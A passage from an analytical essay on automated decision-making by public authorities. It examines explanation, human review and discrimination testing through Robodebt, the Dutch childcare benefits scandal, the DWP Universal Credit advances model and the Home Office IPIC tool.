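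One condition bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the data, which could hinder an independent audit. An outside auditor might have to work within the organisation and under its control, which is a poor arrangement if the organisation has something to hide. The extended permission also doesn't require testing. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test once the postponed rules apply. The housing formula probably falls outside the AI Act, so an EU council would have to find a ground for testing it in the GDPR and national law.

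Some organisations may prefer to guess people's ethnicity from their names to avoid an awkward question on the form, but a deliberate guess about ethnicity probably counts as special category data too. Wrong guesses also make differences between groups look smaller. If the council put one person in ten into the wrong group, true error rates of 10% and 20% in two groups of equal size would look like 11% and 19%. Disability can't be guessed from names. A voluntary survey of a sample of applicants, with the answers kept from caseworkers, is probably the best option.

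### Who should have to find the unfairness?

Many lawyers think fairness depends on explanation, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand. The Court of Justice relied on this idea in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The idea is right about the hearing, and it also applies to groups to some extent. The woman with care costs could contest her refusal because her letter showed how the council had worked out her rent share. If twenty people made the same complaint, a competent manager would start to question the formula. Organisations often first learn from complaints that they have something to test.

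Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more sceptical. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), they pointed out that data protection gives rights to individuals, while the harm algorithms do typically comes from how they classify groups. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", similar to the fiction that people control their data by ticking a consent box. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and those who do use one may find that they can't change anything. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale described this danger as "an illusion of remedy". They wanted regulators and civil society groups to have the power to review a whole system for accuracy and bias, and organisations to build better systems from the start.

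The burden also falls on the people least able to carry it. Singh's (2026) *Equality Impact Assessment (EqIA)* of the ICO's draft guidance notes that people in lower socio-economic groups are more likely to face automated decisions in welfare and public services. A family about to lose its home can reasonably check how many children are on its file, but it can't be expected to estimate the error rate for disabled applicants.

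Regulators can only help if they act, and an audit every two years is no use to someone who must leave on Friday. Audits also look for patterns, so a formula that wrongly refused 10% of eligible people in every group would pass a test of equal treatment. It would still wrongly refuse 100 of the 1,000 eligible people, and each of them needs reasons and a hearing. Edwards and Veale therefore make a strong case against relying on explanations to police discrimination, but a much weaker case against giving people explanations at all.

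The council has the files and chose the formula, so it should have to show that the formula treats groups equally, and an auditor should check its work. If the audit finds that the formula has been refusing eligible disabled people at twice the rate of other eligible people, the council should reopen its refusals of disabled applicants without waiting for anyone to ask, because many of those applicants will have read an accurate letter and found nothing in it to dispute.

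## What went wrong when public authorities automated decisions?

Australia's government used even simpler arithmetic than the fictional housing formula to raise debts against real people. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In the same decade, the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and used nationality to help decide whom to check. Nobody has shown that two newer British systems did comparable harm. The departments that run them say that a person always makes the decision.

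### Robodebt

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office has yearly figures from employers. The Robodebt scheme compared the two and asked people to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove their answer, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

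Suppose a student gets a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$400. (The real rules are more complicated.) She studies for 13 fortnights and earns nothing, then stops claiming and works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She owes nothing, but her yearly income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The computer assumes she earned that average while studying, which would have cut her benefit by A$300 a fortnight, so it calculates a debt of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900.

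Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed people's earnings were stable all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The scheme required recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. The student in the example would have had to prove that she earned nothing while she studied, when no employer was issuing her payslips. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and left out the helpline's phone number.

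Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences themselves and could ask employers for details. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports. Staff could still correct a debt for someone who produced payslips, but the method stayed in place. The Commission called the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

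The method was also unlawful. The scheme did not comply with the income calculation rules in Australia's Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. Tribunals later ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Those rulings did not bind the department in other people's cases, and it avoided a binding ruling by not appealing.

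Ministers defended the scheme for years as a way to recover money people owed, and said recipients could correct the figures. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt had no legal basis. In 2020 it reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, settled a class action and apologised. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

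The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor and audit it. It also recommended that authorities tell people when they face an automated decision and how to challenge it.

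### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks afterwards whether they qualified. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) carried out the investigation reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2011, the tax authority focused more on fraud, partly because of political choices. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

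The tax authority used a risk model to select applications for staff to check. Amnesty International found that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who reviewed a flagged application was not told why the model had given it a high score. The official therefore had a reason to distrust the applicant but no way to check whether it was a good reason.

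Parents learned even less. The authority stopped payments and demanded thousands of euros back, often without saying which documents were missing. For years it also applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a parent who couldn't prove a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this rule until October 2019.

The authority also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). A press article reprinted in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly reports that people on the list couldn't find out why they were on it, and that being listed raised their score in the childcare system. An unproven suspicion could therefore make the next application look risky too.

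The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority replied that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of its benefits division admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete. By then the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of parents as disproportionately harsh, and journalists and members of parliament were pursuing the story.

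The investigation found three unlawful practices. The tax authority had kept second nationalities it didn't need, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The last two were also discriminatory. The authority had some reason to consider nationality, since a foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence. But the regulator concluded the model could have worked with a less intrusive use of the data, and the tax authority could not show that it needed nationality for any of these purposes. The junior finance minister accepted the findings, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

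The tax authority removed nationality from the model in October 2018 and finished deleting the data on second nationalities by mid-2020, Pinsent Masons reports. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The regulator fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over its use of nationality data and €3.7 million over the blacklist. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons questioned how meaningful such fines are, since the state pays them with taxpayers' money and gets the money back.

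Removing nationality from the model would not have prevented the whole affair. Teams looking for organised fraud chose some cases themselves, and an internal investigation found that managers had told staff to judge fraud risk by nationality and appearance, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The all-or-nothing rule then turned small mistakes into large debts, however the authority had chosen the case.

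The problem has come up again. In July 2025 the regulator completed an investigation into another tax database, the Risk Analysis Model, and six similar systems, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

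### The benefit-advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. In the 18 months after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let people apply for advances online, it received an estimated 100,000 fraudulent requests, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Among other responses, DWP introduced a machine learning model in 2021 to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee then decides whether to pay the requests the model rates as high-risk.

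That employee doesn't see the score and isn't told that the model referred the request. DWP also sends staff some low-risk requests. This is much better than the Dutch arrangement, because a reviewer who sees no score can't defer to it, and the low-risk requests show what the model misses. Staff can probably still guess that something looked wrong, since the system pays other requests automatically.

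But a caseworker who doesn't know about the model's part in a referral can't explain it to the claimant. DWP states in its general privacy policy that it may use AI to prevent fraud, but claimants can't tell from this whether a model picked out their request. DWP could record the reason for each referral separately and disclose it once the caseworker has decided, except where that would really help fraudsters.

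DWP's fairness assessment for 2024–25, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group. That group is people aged 35–44 for the age rows, UK nationals for nationality, and people who reported no illness for the last row.

| Group | How often the model referred a request | How often staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|
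| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for older people are the most worrying. The model referred people aged 55–65 almost three times as often as the comparison group, but staff were much less likely to find a reason to refuse them. For people aged 66 and over, the referral rate was 49 times as high, though they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP conceded that for some age groups "the model is not working as effectively as we would expect".

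The nationality result is harder to judge. Staff refused referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate, so a referral was about equally reliable for both groups. But requests from non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be checked and then approved. Whether that is fair depends on how much a check burdens the person. The median delay for those whom staff approved was one day, which is short but could matter to someone with no money for food.

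The assessment also depends heavily on staff making the right decisions. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refuses payment. If an employee wrongly refuses a genuine claimant who couldn't find a document in time, DWP still counts the referral as a success for the model.

DWP tested for bias on only one legally protected characteristic, age. It couldn't test for bias on race, sex or disability because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall reports that Amnesty told MPs DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In *Bridges*, the police also lacked the data to test their software for bias, but the court still found that they had breached the equality duty.

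DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and considers concerns about discrimination minimal. It argues that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a group can have a high referral rate without being more dishonest. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why referrals of older people were so often wrong. DWP promised to retrain the model. The benefits are also small. The model directly saved under £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused, and DWP would not say whether this exceeded the cost.

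Most of this became public because outsiders kept asking. DWP had told Parliament that publishing its trial results would help fraudsters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, and in July 2024 the ICO let it withhold further details of its models. The charity Public Law Project then obtained an earlier internal analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP published the newer assessment in July 2025 and, that December, a transparency record with 17 fields withheld.

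In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That may be literally accurate, because the advances model refers requests to a decision-maker and not to an investigator, but the minister gave no rates and so avoided the question about equality.

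### The Home Office tool

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends which cases officials should act on next and what they might do. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the Home Office had used it since 2019–20, and that it covered about 41,000 people facing removal from the UK and made recommendations for both adults and children.

In a freedom of information case, the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and uses no profiling. Staff write rules that search for suitable records, the tool returns a prioritised list, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no targets for either. If the rules only sort cases by simple facts, such as whether an appeal is pending, the denial of profiling may be correct. It is much less convincing if they assess someone's risk or vulnerability. The Home Office also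 stresses that nobody trained the tool on data, but a tool can profile people without such training. The housing formula, for example, would still be profiling if someone had chosen its weights by hand.

Officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one, according to manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. The group also points out that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. When there is a backlog of cases, these differences give officials a reason to accept whatever the system recommends, even if they have no target to meet.

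The Home Office may have a sensible motive for requiring reasons only for rejections, since those reasons can reveal a badly written rule and most acceptances may be obvious. But the requirement makes officials do extra work only when they disagree, and experiments suggest that people correct fewer errors when a correction takes extra work. An acceptance without reasons also leaves little evidence that anyone considered the case. Asking for one specific sentence either way would remove the imbalance, though officials might start pasting in a stock phrase.

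Lawyers for people in immigration detention say they have seen no evidence that the Home Office tells people about IPIC, and that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without recording reasons, according to Privacy International. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the group's complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. This evidence comes from manuals and one side of a dispute, so it is weaker than a Royal Commission's findings. It shows how IPIC could encourage careless review, but not how often officials accept a wrong recommendation.

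### Explanation, review and legal basis

| | Explanation | Human review | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unclear letters about a simple calculation | The computer raised debts unless the person produced evidence | The calculation broke social security law |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents often didn't know what they had done wrong | Officials saw that the model had flagged a case, but not why | The use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory |
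| Advances model | A general privacy notice and a heavily redacted public record | An employee decides without seeing the score, but nobody has published how often they are right | Mostly untested for discrimination |
| Home Office tool | No sign that people know about it | Rejecting takes more work than accepting | Disputed in a complaint to the ICO |

A better explanation would have helped many Robodebt recipients. If the letter had said "we assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight", the student would have seen the mistake at once, and lawyers might have challenged the method years earlier. But a better explanation would not have made the debt lawful. Someone who understood the calculation but had lost their payslips would still have received a demand the government had no right to send.

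The same is true of the Dutch model. "We are checking your application partly because you are not Dutch" would have accurately explained unlawful discrimination. It would have given parents a strong case, which is one reason to require such explanations, but the proper remedy was to stop using nationality. A parent who knew exactly which receipt was missing would still have owed just as much under the all-or-nothing rule.

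Human review would have had mixed results too. An Australian official who phoned the student's employer would have found out when she actually worked, but one who only checked the division would have confirmed the A$3,900. In the Netherlands, some of the discrimination came from the staff, so more human involvement of that kind would have made it worse.

Robodebt also shows that a system can be opaque without being complex. The calculation was a simple division by 26, but recipients struggled because the letters were unclear, and the public didn't know that government lawyers had doubted the method. IPIC uses written rules instead of a trained model, yet the people it affects may not know it exists. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI likewise objected to secrecy and a lack of checks, whether or not the model was complex. If an authority replaces a machine learning model with a simple formula,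 its decisions become easier to explain, but it still has to explain them.

What happens when nobody acts may matter more than the system's complexity. Under Robodebt, a person who didn't respond ended up with a debt. DWP's model can't refuse an advance on its own, so an employee has to act before the claimant loses it. That doesn't guarantee a careful decision, but it puts the first burden on the department rather than the person who needs the money.

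None of the four authorities found and published the problem by itself. The problems were exposed by recipients who went to court in Australia, tip-offs and journalists in the Netherlands, and persistent campaign groups in the UK. The Dutch tax authority's false denial in 2017 is a good reason for regulators to inspect a system instead of relying on a letter about it.

### Has any system withstood scrutiny?

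The advances model is the best candidate of the four, with large reservations. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, looked into claims that the model discriminated by nationality. It visited DWP, saw classified information and closed the case in August 2026 with no further action. The IMA says in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it is satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model.

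The model withstood a challenge partly because DWP let an outside body examine unpublished information. DWP could also show that it hides scores from staff, checks some low-risk requests and measures at least some differences between groups. The Dutch tax authority could not have passed the same inspection, because its model used nationality as an input. Austria's jobseeker system also withstood a challenge, in court in 2025, but never got beyond a pilot.

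However, the IMA asked a narrow question, and outsiders can't check its answer because the evidence is secret. Leaving out nationality doesn't stop other inputs from acting as proxies for it. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, which seems to conflict with a referral rate 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. Both can be true if people from outside the EU account for most of the difference, or if the IMA doesn't count an extra check as a disadvantage, but its summary doesn't explain this. Its remit also doesn't cover older claimants as a group, for whom DWP's own figures look worst.

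DWP is testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, and again says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A mistaken review could harm a claimant more than a day's delay would, because the claimant may already depend on the payments. Before DWP extends the test, it could publish referral and outcome rates for each group, and have an independent reviewer re-examine a sample of the claims that staff reduced or stopped.
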